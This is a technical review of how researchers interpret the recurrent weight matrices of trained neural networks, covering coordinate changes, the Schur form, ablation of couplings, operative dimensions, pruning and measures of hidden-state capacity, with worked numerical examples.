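Orhan and Pitkow's index of non-normality suggests that their networks varied. For the adding problem with an identity start, the standard error was 1.02 on a mean of 2.33. Even if only four runs had succeeded, the standard deviation would have been about 2, almost as large as the mean. Since the index can't be negative, some of these networks were probably close to normal and others far from it. Plotting each network's profile would show whether they all had a bump.

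### How much do networks trained on one task differ?

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared 3,400 networks trained on four tasks: flip-flop memory, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking position from movement. In the basic setting, they trained 50 tanh networks of 128 units on each task from different random starts and stopped training at the same loss. To compare two recurrent matrices, they searched for the ordering of the units that brought the matrices closest together, then took the square root of the sum of the remaining squared differences.

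Harder tasks made the networks' activity over time more alike but their weights more different. Lengthening the delay in the comparison task, for example, had both effects. Huang and colleagues suggest that harder tasks push each network's weights further from their starting values, and so further from the other networks' weights. Larger networks had more similar weights and activity, provided the researchers held constant how strongly training reshaped the networks. Penalties that favoured sparse or low-rank weights also made weights and activity more similar.

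With the starting weights that Huang and colleagues used, the distance between the weights of two untrained 128-unit networks is already about 9 before renumbering. Part of the difference between trained networks may therefore be left over from their random starts. The starting distance is the same for easy and hard tasks, so it can't explain why the distance between trained networks grows with task difficulty. The measure also doesn't correct for sign flips, so two equivalent tanh networks can appear far apart.

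Networks that perform the same memory task can also differ in the rank of their recurrent matrices. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear networks that receive a single number and must reproduce it after a delay. One solution has a recurrent matrix of rank 1, which holds the number steady along a single direction. Another gives the same output at the end of the delay but requires a high-rank matrix, because it passes the number along a chain of many directions and amplifies it as it goes.

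The solution a network learns depends on what the optimisation favours. Ordinary training from small starting weights finds something close to the rank-one solution, which keeps the weights small. When Qian and Pehlevan optimised networks to keep their activity low, the solutions became chain-like, with some feedback along the chain. These networks were also the most sensitive to noise. Both kinds of network store just one number, so the rank of a trained matrix may reflect what training minimised more than how much memory the task requires.

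The starting weights can also determine which type of solution a network learns. Turner (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, traced the type of solution a two-unit network learned to its initial weights. Some features vary less between runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks that learned to switch between rhythms had several different internal structures for the same task and loss function, but in most runs the units that produced the theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the others. Repeated training was needed to distinguish that feature from those that arose by chance in a single run.

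## Rewriting the matrix in other coordinates

A change of coordinates can reveal a chain whose links each involve many units. Here is a linear network of three units whose input enters every unit with weight 1:

```
W = | 1   0   0 |
    | 2   1  −1 |
    | 1   3  −2 |
```

After the inputs 3, 1 and 4, the hidden state is (8, 12, 15). Neither the matrix nor the state has an obvious pattern. But consider a single input of 1. It arrives as (1, 1, 1), and repeated multiplication by W turns it into (1, 2, 2), then (1, 2, 3), and then (1, 1, 1) again. If we use these three directions as coordinates, the state becomes (4, 1, 3), which is the three inputs with the latest first, and the matrix becomes a cyclic shift:

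```
| 0  0  1 |
| 1  0  0 |
| 0  1  0 |
```

The three directions are U, WU and W²U, the columns of the controllability matrix.

### Blocks that each hold one past input

Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied this idea to trained tanh networks. In their tasks, the network first receives a series of vectors, one per step, with each entry either +1 or −1. Input then stops, and the network must keep producing new vectors, each a fixed linear function f of the previous ones. In the simplest task, f returns the oldest vector in the series, so the network repeats the sequence over and over. The main experiments used eight vectors of eight entries each, or 64 bits in total.

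The team derived a circuit that could solve any task of this type. It divides the hidden state into eight blocks of eight dimensions. At each step, the contents of blocks 2 through 8 each move down one block, and block 8 receives the value of f calculated from all the blocks. The readout weights read block 8. A block is a set of directions, so each block can involve every unit in the network. For the repeating task, f copies block 1 into block 8, so the circuit is a cyclic shift of whole blocks.

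To find the blocks in a trained network, the researchers use its weights:

1. Take the directions that the readout weights read, the directions through which the input enters, or a mixture of the two, as block 8.
2. Multiply these directions by W to get block 7, multiply again to get block 6, and continue down to block 1.
3. Remove any part of a block that lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalues smaller than 1 in size, because activity in those directions dies out.
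4. Run the network and use the main directions of its remaining activity to describe the rest of the hidden state.
5. Rewrite W and the hidden states in these coordinates.

In a 128-unit network trained on the repeating task, the hidden states show no meaningful pattern when examined unit by unit. In the new coordinates, each stored vector moves from block to block, and W has the links expected from the circuit.

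The method can fail even when the network's eigenvalues match the theory, because it inverts a matrix and the result is sensitive to small errors in the chosen directions.

### Predicted and learned eigenvalues

Eigenvalues allow a test that doesn't require finding the right coordinates. For the repeating task, the circuit has 64 eigenvalues, eight at each of eight angles spaced 45 degrees apart. Karuvally and colleagues trained networks on four tasks with 20 random seeds and compared the angles of the learned eigenvalues with the predicted ones. Without a penalty on large weights, the average errors and test accuracies were:

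| Task | Error, 64 units | Accuracy, 64 units | Error, 128 units | Accuracy, 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sequence | no comparison possible | 97% | 0.0005 | 100% |
| Second task | 0.0075 | 100% | 0.0055 | 98% |
| Third task | 0.0026 | 100% | 0.0031 | 98% |
| Fourth task | 0.0112 | 94% | 0.0022 | 100% |

If these errors are in radians, the largest is about 0.6 degrees. The table has no untrained networks for comparison, but we can estimate a baseline for the repeating task. If eigenvalues were spread evenly around the circle, their average distance from the nearest predicted angle would be about 0.2, which is 400 times the error of the 128-unit networks.

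The exception is the repeating task with 64 units, where the circuit needs all 64 dimensions. The number of learned eigenvalues didn't match the prediction, so the comparison was impossible, but the networks still reached 97% accuracy. The team concludes that these networks stored the sequence in compressed form. Similar compression in a network that had to hold 80 bits also made its rewritten hidden states hard to interpret.

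The comparison ignores the sizes of the eigenvalues. The researchers argue that tanh stops activity from growing without limit, so an eigenvalue larger than 1 can still maintain a stable cycle. The argument is reasonable, but ignoring the sizes makes the test easier to pass.

The task also makes agreement likely. A linear network that can repeat any eight-step sequence forever needs eigenvalues whose eighth power is 1, whatever its weights. The other tasks are similar, because linear networks with the same outputs normally differ only in their coordinates. The matching angles are therefore good evidence that the trained tanh networks behave almost linearly on these tasks. They are weaker evidence for blocks, since any nearly linear solution would have the same angles.

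### The same circuit as a travelling wave

Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann (2024), in *Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks*, reinterpreted the circuit's blocks as positions along a line, with stored values travelling along it as waves and f determining what enters at the start. They also trained networks with offsets and used a linear network to approximate their behaviour near a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. The errors in the angles ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0152, and the 64-unit networks on the repeating task again had no valid comparison.

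An earlier paper, *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023), compared a hidden state that carries waves to a stack onto which the network pushes each new input. Its networks had waves built in, while Karuvally and colleagues' networks learned them through ordinary training.

But whether anything travels depends on the coordinates. Take the cyclic shift with four units, and describe its state by the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), all scaled to length 1. The matrix becomes

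```
| 1   0   0   0 |
| 0  −1   0   0 |
| 0   0   0   1 |
| 0   0  −1   0 |
```

The first value stays constant, the second changes sign at every step, and the last two make a quarter turn together. Nothing moves along a line in these coordinates, although the linear network is the same. We could therefore describe the calculation in the trained networks either as waves or as a set of rotations. The block description is easier for people to use because each block holds one input.

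The 2024 paper also explains when the search for blocks fails. Multiplying by W gives the right directions only if f contributes nothing while the inputs are still arriving. This is true of the repeating task, because block 1 stays empty until all eight vectors are in. If f adds the blocks together, as in a Fibonacci sequence, the network starts adding as soon as it has the first input, and the sums get mixed into the later directions. In one of the other tasks, the blocks' contents didn't match the prediction in the first few steps but did from step 16.

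### The Schur form

The search for blocks uses the input or readout weights. The Schur form needs only W. Any square matrix can be written in perpendicular coordinates so that everything on one side of the diagonal is zero. The eigenvalues then lie on the diagonal, and the entries on the other side are one-way couplings between the new directions. For example:

```
W = | −0.3   0.4   1.0 |      Schur form = | 0.5   0     0   |
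    |  1.0   0.9  −0.8 |                   | 1.8   0.5   0   |
    |  0.4   1.6   0.9 |                   | 0     1.8   0.5 |
```

The new directions are (2, 2, −1), (−1, 2, 2) and (2, −1, 2), each divided by 3. The Schur form shows a chain that is hard to see in the matrix on the left. Each direction keeps half of its value and passes 1.8 times its value to the next.

If a linear network with this matrix starts with a value of 1 in the first direction, the length of its state grows to 1.9, 3.7 and 5.0 over the next three steps, then falls to about 0.6 by the tenth. From the eigenvalues alone, we would expect any state to halve at each step. A normal matrix has no one-way couplings and can't produce this temporary growth. *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes test systems built this way, with three eigenvalues on the diagonal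 and two couplings beside it. In the most non-normal system, the couplings bring the eigenvectors within 1 or 2 degrees of each other.

If we keep the entries real, a complex pair of eigenvalues appears as a two-by-two rotation block. We can put the eigenvalues in any order, and changing the order changes the individual couplings. The sum of the squared couplings in the complex version stays the same, and its square root is the index of non-normality that Orhan and Pitkow used. The index is 2.5 for the example above.

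For most matrices, eigenvector coordinates would remove the couplings entirely. But when the eigenvectors are nearly parallel, small changes in the matrix can change these coordinates greatly. Dräger therefore prefers the Schur form, and orders the eigenvalues by size to make different trained networks comparable.

Every matrix has a Schur form, so a triangular form is not evidence that the network learned a chain. Even in a large random matrix with independent Gaussian entries, the one-way couplings account for about half of the sum of squared entries.

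### Training in Schur form

Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, trained a network whose recurrent matrix was in Schur form from the start. This let them adjust its rotation blocks, couplings and perpendicular directions separately. They also didn't have to calculate the Schur form after training, a calculation that can be inaccurate for strongly non-normal matrices. Penalties kept the eigenvalues close to 1 in size and discouraged large couplings.

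On the copy task with a 200-step delay, a 128-unit network did as well as networks restricted to orthogonal matrices. Its trained matrix consisted almost entirely of rotation blocks, with angles spread roughly evenly around the circle. This is much like the solution Henaff and colleagues built by hand. Kerg and colleagues conclude that the network learned to eliminate one-way couplings.

That conclusion is doubtful because the network started with an orthogonal matrix, so it had no couplings to eliminate and its angles were already spread out. The result does show that the network could learn this task without adding couplings.

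The result on Penn Treebank text is stronger evidence of learning. That network had 1,024 units and also started from an orthogonal matrix, but it developed many couplings below the diagonal, even though the penalty on couplings was 100 times as strong as in the copy task. The rotation angles also clustered, and the average size of the eigenvalues was about 0.958, which halves a signal in about 16 steps. On a third task, recognising digits from scrambled pixels, couplings were present but weaker than for text.

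Kerg and colleagues also describe a delay line in the text network, because the entries just below the diagonal were larger on average than those further away. But every second entry just below the diagonal lies inside a rotation block, where a large value is part of a rotation. The remaining entries, which would form the delay line, were relatively small. A band in Schur coordinates can therefore be as misleading as one in the original matrix.

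The couplings seem to have improved prediction modestly. With 1,024 units and trained on 150-character stretches, the network scored 1.47 bits per character, compared with 1.51 for the best orthogonal network. With equal parameter counts, the scores were 1.47 and 1.49. An LSTM did better, at 1.37, so the design was not the best choice for text even in 2019.

Since then, researchers have used the Schur form mainly to analyse networks trained in the ordinary way. Dräger applies it to tanh networks and removes selected couplings to see which ones matter. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) extends it to transformers by approximating each layer with a matrix, and attributes a bottleneck in signal flow to couplings that training produced.

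### From weights to programs

A good choice of coordinates can make a network simple enough to rewrite as a short program. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for small recurrent networks trained on tasks with lists of integers or bits. They first searched for the smallest network that solved each task perfectly. Its weights typically still looked random, which the team attributes to the many ways of writing the same network.

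If the hidden state's update is linear apart from offsets, the method simplifies the weights in five steps:

1. Rescale and mix the hidden dimensions so that they vary equally and independently, which makes the next calculation more stable.
2. Rewrite W in Jordan form, which has the eigenvalues on the diagonal and, where a matrix can't be made fully diagonal, ones beside them.
3. Use the freedom that remains within each Jordan block to simplify the input weights.
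4. Remove unnecessary offsets.
5. Round weights that are within 0.01 of an integer.

The method then looks for a grid of integers or a set of bits in the hidden states and searches for simple formulas that connect them.

One network learned to output the sum of the last five numbers. Without the simplification, the program had five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and updates such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. With it, the variables started at zero and the updates were

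```
next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
```

The output was the sum of the five new values. This is a shift register, and the method found it using only the network and its data.

The method produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. It succeeded on all the tasks that required summing the last two to seven numbers or recalling a number from one to five steps earlier. It failed on the running maximum and minimum, and on finding the most common number in a list. The benchmark left out tasks that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so 52% is the success rate for networks that already worked. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks from examples, but failed 13 of the 32 that the method solved. That comparison dates from January 2024 and doesn't show how current language models would perform.

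According to Michaud and colleagues, failures occur mainly when noise or nonlinearity blurs the grid of hidden states, or when a network stores continuous quantities that don't fit a grid. Jordan form is also fragile, because adding one tiny weight to a shift register can change its Jordan form from a chain to a diagonal matrix. A practical method therefore needs a rule for which small differences to ignore.

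### The circularity objection

If researchers choose coordinates with a theory in mind, the rewritten matrix may match the theory regardless of what the network learned. The search for blocks is open to this objection because researchers compute each block by multiplying the previous one by W, so a link from one block to the next follows from how they define the blocks.

Consider the two-unit matrix with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, with input to unit 1. Its two eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, and it is nothing like a shift register. But if we use U and WU as coordinates, it becomes

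```
| 0   −0.45 |
| 1    1.4  |
```

Any two-unit network that passes the controllability test would give the same 1 below the diagonal. With more units and one input, the procedure always gives a full chain of ones, even for random weights, and everything specific to W is in the last column. For the repeating task, only the final link, from block 1 back to block 8, and any leakage into the remaining directions could therefore have contradicted the theory. The chain of links between the other blocks adds little evidence for it.

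Nonlinear changes of coordinates can match a network to far more algorithms than linear ones can. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies maps that match a network's internal states to the variables of a proposed algorithm. Researchers test such a map by replacing part of the network's state with values from another input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. They also trained maps that passed the test with 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. In a language model they followed through training, linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained.

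Restricting the search to linear coordinates is therefore a safeguard, but it can miss structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences using clearly nonlinear codes. It also notes a dispute in neuroscience over whether arbitrary linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive.

One reply to the objection is that eigenvalues don't depend on the coordinates, so a researcher can't create a match in them by choosing convenient directions. In the two-unit example, the last column still gives the sum of the eigenvalues, 1.4, and their product, 0.45. But eigenvalues can't identify every kind of memory, since all the eigenvalues of a plain shift register are zero.

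Another reply is that researchers can fix a prediction before training. Karuvally and colleagues derived their predicted angles from f alone, so the trained weights had no influence on them. This protects against adjusting the theory to fit the result. But a prediction is most informative when networks could solve the task without satisfying it, and a nearly linear network could hardly solve this task without having these angles.

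In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) studied the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that takes 50 internal steps to classify an image, and approximated single steps by matrices. In Schur form, the one-way part was 0.99 times the size of the whole matrix, compared with 0.93 when the recurrent part was untrained and 0.71 for a random matrix. Training therefore strengthened the one-way couplings, although most of the effect was present without it.

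The network's activity also passes through its 4,096 units like a wave, and the one-way chain in the Schur form was a possible explanation. If the chain produced the wave, units earlier in the chain should peak earlier. Hannagan found a rank correlation of −0.08 between a unit's position in the chain and the time of its peak, so the chain didn't explain the wave. The matrix changes at every step, and the order of the chain changes with it. The strong one-way couplings found with the Schur form are real, but their role in the network's behaviour remains unknown.

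## Removing parts of the matrix and measuring what fails

Researchers can learn what a coupling does by removing it and seeing what the network can no longer do, a method called ablation. A pattern in a heat map needs this kind of test before it counts as part of how the network works, and neither RUM paper reports one for the diagonal.

### How to run the test

Researchers set the chosen entries of W to zero, leave the input and readout weights unchanged, and run the network on new sequences from the same task. If the pattern appears only after a change of coordinates, they rewrite W in the new coordinates, set the entries to zero there, and convert the matrix back.

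Take a linear network of two units whose input enters unit 1 and whose readout uses only unit 2:

```
W = | 1  0 |
    | 1  0 |
```

Unit 1 holds a number, and unit 2 receives a copy of it at every step. If we remove the lower-left entry, the output drops to zero, although unit 1 still holds the number. If we remove the upper-left entry instead, unit 1 loses the number at the next step and unit 2 loses it one step later. Both removals ruin the output, but only the second erases the stored number. So an ablation can show that a network needs a part without showing that the part stores anything.

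Refitting the readout weights after the first removal would restore a perfect output, because the new readout could use unit 1. Dräger points out that refitting tests only whether the altered hidden states still contain the information. To test whether the original network relied on the removed part, researchers have to keep the original readout.

### Removing one-way couplings

Dräger applied this test to the one-way couplings in the Schur form of trained tanh networks. The leading group contains the directions whose eigenvalues are at least 0.9 times as large as the largest one. The couplings then fall into three blocks, one within the leading group, one within the remaining directions, and one from the remaining directions into the leading group. Removing any of these blocks leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so any change in behaviour must come from the loss of the couplings.

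Dräger's version of the copy task has the same form as Karuvally and colleagues' repeating task, with eight symbols of eight values each. A network's score is the share of correct values in the first 128 symbols it produces, or 16 repetitions. Dräger trained networks of 56, 64 and 72 units and reports ablations for two of the 72-unit networks, both of which had perfect scores before ablation.

The first network started from an orthogonal matrix and trained without constraints. Its scores were:

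| Couplings removed | Share of values correct |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Within the remaining directions | 1.00 |
| Within the leading group | 0.88 |
| From the remaining directions into the leading group | 0.63 |
| All three blocks | 0.62 |

Guessing would score 0.5. A network that reproduced about a quarter of the values reliably and guessed the rest would score 0.63.

The leading group had 64 directions, which left only eight others. The harmless block therefore contained at most 28 couplings, compared with 512 in the block that mattered most and nearly 2,000 within the leading group. Dräger doesn't report how much of the matrix's total weight the harmless block contained in this network, so removing it may have changed the matrix very little. However, the number of couplings doesn't predict the damage, since removing the largest block did less damage than removing the block of 512.

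The 512 couplings may help to load the sequence rather than to hold it. In a linear network with this Schur form, the leading group would not feed into the other eight directions, and activity in those directions would probably die away soon after the input stopped. The couplings out of them would then have most of their effect while the sequence was arriving. A score averaged over 128 symbols can't distinguish a failure to load from a failure to hold, but a separate score for each repetition might.

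In the second network, the same removals changed nothing. A constraint during training had kept its matrix as separate blocks in perpendicular coordinates, so it had almost no one-way couplings to remove. The copy task can therefore be solved without these couplings, even though the first network depended on them. The result is not evidence that the second network could tolerate damage.

Removing the first network's 28 harmless couplings gives a different matrix that behaves almost identically on one task. The two matrices are approximately equivalent, but unlike renumbered copies of a network, they might behave differently on another task.

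Dräger also trained three 64-unit networks on each of three other tasks. One was a flip-flop task with three channels, and another was to generate a sine wave at a frequency set by a cue. In the third, context-dependent integration, a cue tells the network which of two signals to add up over time. The error is the fraction of the target's variance that the output fails to match, so 0 is perfect and a constant output at the target's average scores 1. The table gives means and standard errors:

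| Task | Error before removal | Increase without couplings into the leading group | Increase without couplings within the remaining directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 0.005 | 0.095 ± 0.009 | 0.050 ± 0.005 |
| Sine wave | 0.004 | 1.73 ± 0.34 | 2.08 ± 0.23 |
| Integration | 0.010 | 0.37 ± 0.16 | 0.94 ± 0.03 |

The type of coupling that the copying network could lose without harm was the most damaging to remove in the sine and integration networks. Couplings within the leading group had little effect in the flip-flop and sine networks. (The split depends on each network's own eigenvalues, so the groups can differ greatly in size.)

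Dräger also divided the damage by the relative size of the removed block. For the sine task, the result was 21.1 for the couplings into the leading group and 12.3 for those within the remaining directions. These figures imply that the blocks made up roughly 8% and 17% of the matrix's overall size, yet removing the smaller one did nearly as much damage. So neither the presence of a pattern nor its size shows how much a network uses it.

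### Finding the directions a network uses

Researchers can search for the parts of W that matter without starting from a visible pattern. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) did this for tanh networks of 100 units in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*. They trained 20 networks on context-dependent integration and 20 on generating sine waves.

They first split W into rank-one pieces by singular value decomposition and kept only the largest. They used a generous threshold for matching the original performance, allowing up to four times the full network's error. In one example network for each task, reaching this threshold took 88 of the 100 pieces for integration and 86 for sine waves. Adding a piece sometimes made performance worse. One integration network worked with 60 pieces on a certain type of trial but failed with 61, because the extra piece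 slightly changed the direction in which the state moved at the start of a trial, and the state ended up at the endpoint for the wrong answer.

The team therefore ranked directions by how much their removal changes the network's next step. The method is as follows:

1. Choose more than 100 hidden states along the average paths that the network follows during the task.
2. At each state, find the direction whose removal from W would change the next state most, then the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on.
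3. Weight these directions by their effects and combine them across all the states into one ranked list of "operative dimensions".
4. Rebuild W from only the top dimensions and rerun the task.

The researchers remove a direction a from the outputs of W by replacing W with W − a aᵀW, where a has length 1. If the units' activity is r, the recurrent input is Wr, and the removal changes the next state by an amount proportional to |aᵀWr|. The change is largest when a points along Wr and zero when a is perpendicular to it. The operative dimensions on the output side are therefore the main directions of the recurrent input that the network produces during the task. A similar search on the input side finds directions in the activity that contribute to the recurrent input.

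Far fewer of these dimensions were enough:

| Task | Largest-weight directions, one example network | Operative dimensions, output side | Operative dimensions, input side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine wave | 86 | 29 | 41 |

The operative counts come from averages over 20 networks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large. With these dimensions, the reduced networks produced similar outputs to the full ones and followed nearly the same paths.

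A two-unit example shows how the two rankings can differ. Let W have 0.5 and 0.95 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with input to unit 1 only. The direction with the largest weight is unit 2's, and unit 2 is never active. If we keep only that direction, the network loses all its memory, but keeping only unit 1's direction changes nothing. In the networks of Krause and colleagues, the sizes of the largest pieces of W changed little during training and depended strongly on the starting weights. Much of the matrix's size therefore probably has little to do with the task. This fits the finding of Schuessler and colleagues that a low-rank change can be hidden in large random starting weights.

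The small number of operative dimensions is less surprising given that fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in these networks' activity. If the activity stays within a few dimensions, so does the recurrent input, and the matrix only has to be accurate on those dimensions. Krause and colleagues note the close link between the number of operative dimensions and the number of activity dimensions. The experiment is still informative, because small errors could have built up over many steps and made the reduced network's activity diverge from that of the full network.

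The choice of hidden states also matters. The dimensions worked much worse when the researchers used random states instead of ones the network visits, and using too few states along the paths also weakened them. The method therefore finds what a network uses under the sampled conditions, and may miss dimensions that matter under other conditions. For example, a matrix rebuilt from dimensions found in one context of the integration task performed poorly in the other context, but dimensions found on trials with one answer worked fairly well on trials with the other answer.

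### How good a guide is weight size?

The largest pieces of W are sometimes the ones the network needs. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025), a 256-unit tanh network learned to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Keeping only the 32 largest pieces of W gave 100% accuracy, and removing them reduced accuracy to chance. One likely reason the networks of Krause and colleagues behaved differently is that Rangamani's training, unlike theirs, used a penalty that steadily shrank all the weights. This would have gradually removed unused parts of the random initial matrix.

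*Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (Senthil and Chaudhuri, 2026) compares several ways of choosing which weights to remove. Senthil and Chaudhuri trained 24 networks of 512 units on eight tasks involving working memory, timing and sequences, then removed between 10% and 80% of the recurrent weights without retraining. Averaged over these levels, removing the smallest weights first preserved about 69% of the networks' original accuracy, while removing weights at random preserved about 9%, which is close to chance.

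A better ranking combined each weight with the activity of the two units it connects. If two units with a positive connection fluctuate together, they probably also influence each other by other routes, so the direct connection matters less. Removing the weights with the lowest scores preserved about 75% of the original accuracy. The figure rose to 86% when the researchers removed weights at random, with probabilities based on the scores, and strengthened the remaining weights to compensate. But strengthening weights, like refitting the readout, tests whether a sparser network could do the task rather than which weights the original network used.

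All these networks had zeros on the diagonal of W, because Senthil and Chaudhuri did not allow self-connections. Each unit still kept 90% of its internal value from one step to the next through a fixed term in the update, which is outside W, as is the mechanism that preserves a unit's value in a GRU.

Diagonal state-space models allow a more direct test of whether bright diagonal entries matter. Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *AIRE-Prune*, ranked each unit of such a model by

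```
(size of its readout weights)² × (size of its input weights)² / (1 − d²)
```

where d is the absolute value of the unit's diagonal entry. This is the total squared output that the unit produces in response to a single pulse of input. For example, a unit with d = 0.99 and input and readout weights of size 0.1 scores 0.005. A unit with d = 0.5 and weights of size 1 scores 1.33, about 265 times as much, although its diagonal entry is only half as bright.

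Padhy and colleagues adjusted the units' scores for differences between layers, then removed the units with the lowest scores. Across six long-sequence benchmarks, they could remove an average of 60.8% of the units without retraining, and accuracy fell by only 0.29 percentage points on average. The share removed ranged from 20% on a task with nested lists of operations to 80% on two others. Each removed unit had its own entry on the diagonal, so a full diagonal is poor evidence that a model needs all of its hidden state.

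### When a harmless removal is misleading

A part may seem unnecessary because another part can do the same job. Rangamani's network represented numbers as waves of six frequencies. Removing any one frequency from the readout weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. When Rangamani removed them one after another, accuracy was still 100% after two removals, then fell to 87.3% after three, 28.3% after four, 6.2% after five and 0.9% after all six. Someone who tested only one frequency at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. This test changed the readout weights rather than W, but a recurrent matrix can also contain several parts that do the same job.

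The effects of removing different parts can interact strongly. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) removed blocks from image-recognition models that combine state-space layers with attention. Removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together.

Dräger also notes that a removal may have been harmless only because activity never went in the removed directions. In that case the network doesn't use the coupling on this task, but the coupling might still matter if other inputs drove activity there. Checking this would require measuring how much of the hidden state's activity lies along the removed directions. Dräger did not do this, and the study covers only a few small ungated networks on simple tasks.

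Removing part of W can also have effects that appear only when the test differs from the training task. Hawes and Nolan, whose networks needed many weak pieces of W to cope with unfamiliar speeds, removed individual connections between patterns of activity. They rewrote W in coordinates given by its strongest output directions, so that each diagonal entry shows how strongly a pattern sustains itself. They tested a 512-unit network at half the usual speed, with no cue to mark the reward. Removing the diagonal entry for either of the first two patterns cut the reward to zero, while removing the entry for the fourth or any later pattern had no effect.

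This is close to the test needed for the RUM's diagonal, though it uses different coordinates. Only a few of the diagonal entries turned out to matter, but the faint off-diagonal entries mattered too. When Hawes and Nolan removed the inputs from weaker patterns to either of the first two patterns, starting with the weakest, the reward quickly fell to zero.

Networks that solve the same task equally well can perform differently outside the conditions they were trained on. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a training method that pushes each new network to solve a task differently from earlier ones. The alternative solutions sometimes did better under difficult conditions outside the training range. Similarly, a matrix that still performs the training task after parts of it are removed could fail, or even improve, under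 other conditions.

### When damage is misleading

Removing part of the matrix can also do damage for reasons unrelated to what that part computes. Hawes and Nolan multiplied every recurrent weight by 1.1, which removed nothing and kept every pattern in the matrix, yet the reward fell to 12.8% and the activity moved far outside its normal range.

Kousar and Zia controlled for this problem by comparing each removal with a scrambled change of the same size at the same place in the network. In their smallest hybrid model, the average damage from real and scrambled changes was within about 0.04 percentage points. In an attention-only model, real removals did up to 4.2 points more damage than scrambled ones, so the control can detect when content matters.

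The same idea would work for a recurrent matrix. If D contains only the diagonal of W, removing it subtracts Dh from the recurrent input. A matched control would subtract the entries of Dh in shuffled order, which changes the input by a vector of equal length in a different direction. If both changes did equal damage, the diagonal's position would not explain the result. Dräger's division by size corrects for the size of the removal, but not for how sensitive the network is to changes at that place.

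Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined experiments that push a network into states it would never normally reach. Some of these shifts are harmless because later calculations ignore them. Others activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use, and the network may then produce the output the researchers predicted through those pathways instead of its normal ones. Grant and colleagues studied changes to activity rather than to weights. The risk may be greater when researchers alter W, because the network feeds each altered state back into itself at the next step. Researchers can check for such shifts by recording the hidden states after an ablation and comparing them with those of the intact network.

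## Measuring how much of the hidden state is used

Ablation can show that a network needs part of its matrix, but it doesn't measure how much of the hidden state the network uses. When Dangovski and colleagues wrote that a RUM uses almost the whole capacity of its hidden state, they could have meant any of these quantities:

- the number of units with sizeable recurrent weights, which is all that a bright diagonal shows directly;
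- the rank of W, which in a linear network limits how many independent numbers pass from one step to the next;
- the number of dimensions that the hidden states occupy while the network runs;
- the information about past inputs that someone could recover from the hidden state.

W alone is enough to compute its rank and count the units with sizeable weights. Counting the dimensions the hidden states occupy requires recordings of those states, and measuring how much information can be recovered from them also requires the inputs.

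### Small networks where the counts disagree

The four-unit identity network has four bright units and a rank of 4, but its state occupies only one dimension. Three smaller linear networks show other ways these counts can differ.

The averaging pair has two units. The input enters unit 1, and every entry of W is 0.5. After the inputs 3, 1 and 4, the state is (6, 2). Unit 2 holds half the total of the earlier inputs, and unit 1 holds the same amount plus the latest input. W has rank 1, but the state occupies two dimensions because the input enters along a different direction from W's output.

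The clock is a pair of units whose state starts at (1, 0) and rotates a quarter turn at every step. It has no connection from the input, so its state moves through two dimensions but contains no information about the input.

The halving unit has a diagonal entry of 0.5 and receives inputs of 0 or 1. After the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, its value is 1.625, or 1.101 in binary. The binary digits are the four inputs, latest first.

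| Network | Units with sizeable weights | Rank of W | Dimensions occupied | Recoverable from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | latest input and total of the earlier ones |
| Clock | 2 | 2 | 2 | nothing about the input |
| Halving unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | four binary inputs, if errors stay below 1/16 |

### Stable rank

To discount weak directions, stable rank uses the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which are the sizes of the rank-one pieces in a singular value decomposition, with the largest first. The stable rank is

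```
(σ₁² + σ₂² + ...) / σ₁²
```

The numerator of the stable rank equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries. In the two-unit matrix with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, the squared entries add up to 1.06 and the singular values are 0.9 and 0.5. The stable rank is therefore 1.06 / 0.9², or about 1.31, while the ordinary rank is 2. The two measures agree only when all the nonzero singular values are equal, as in an identity matrix.

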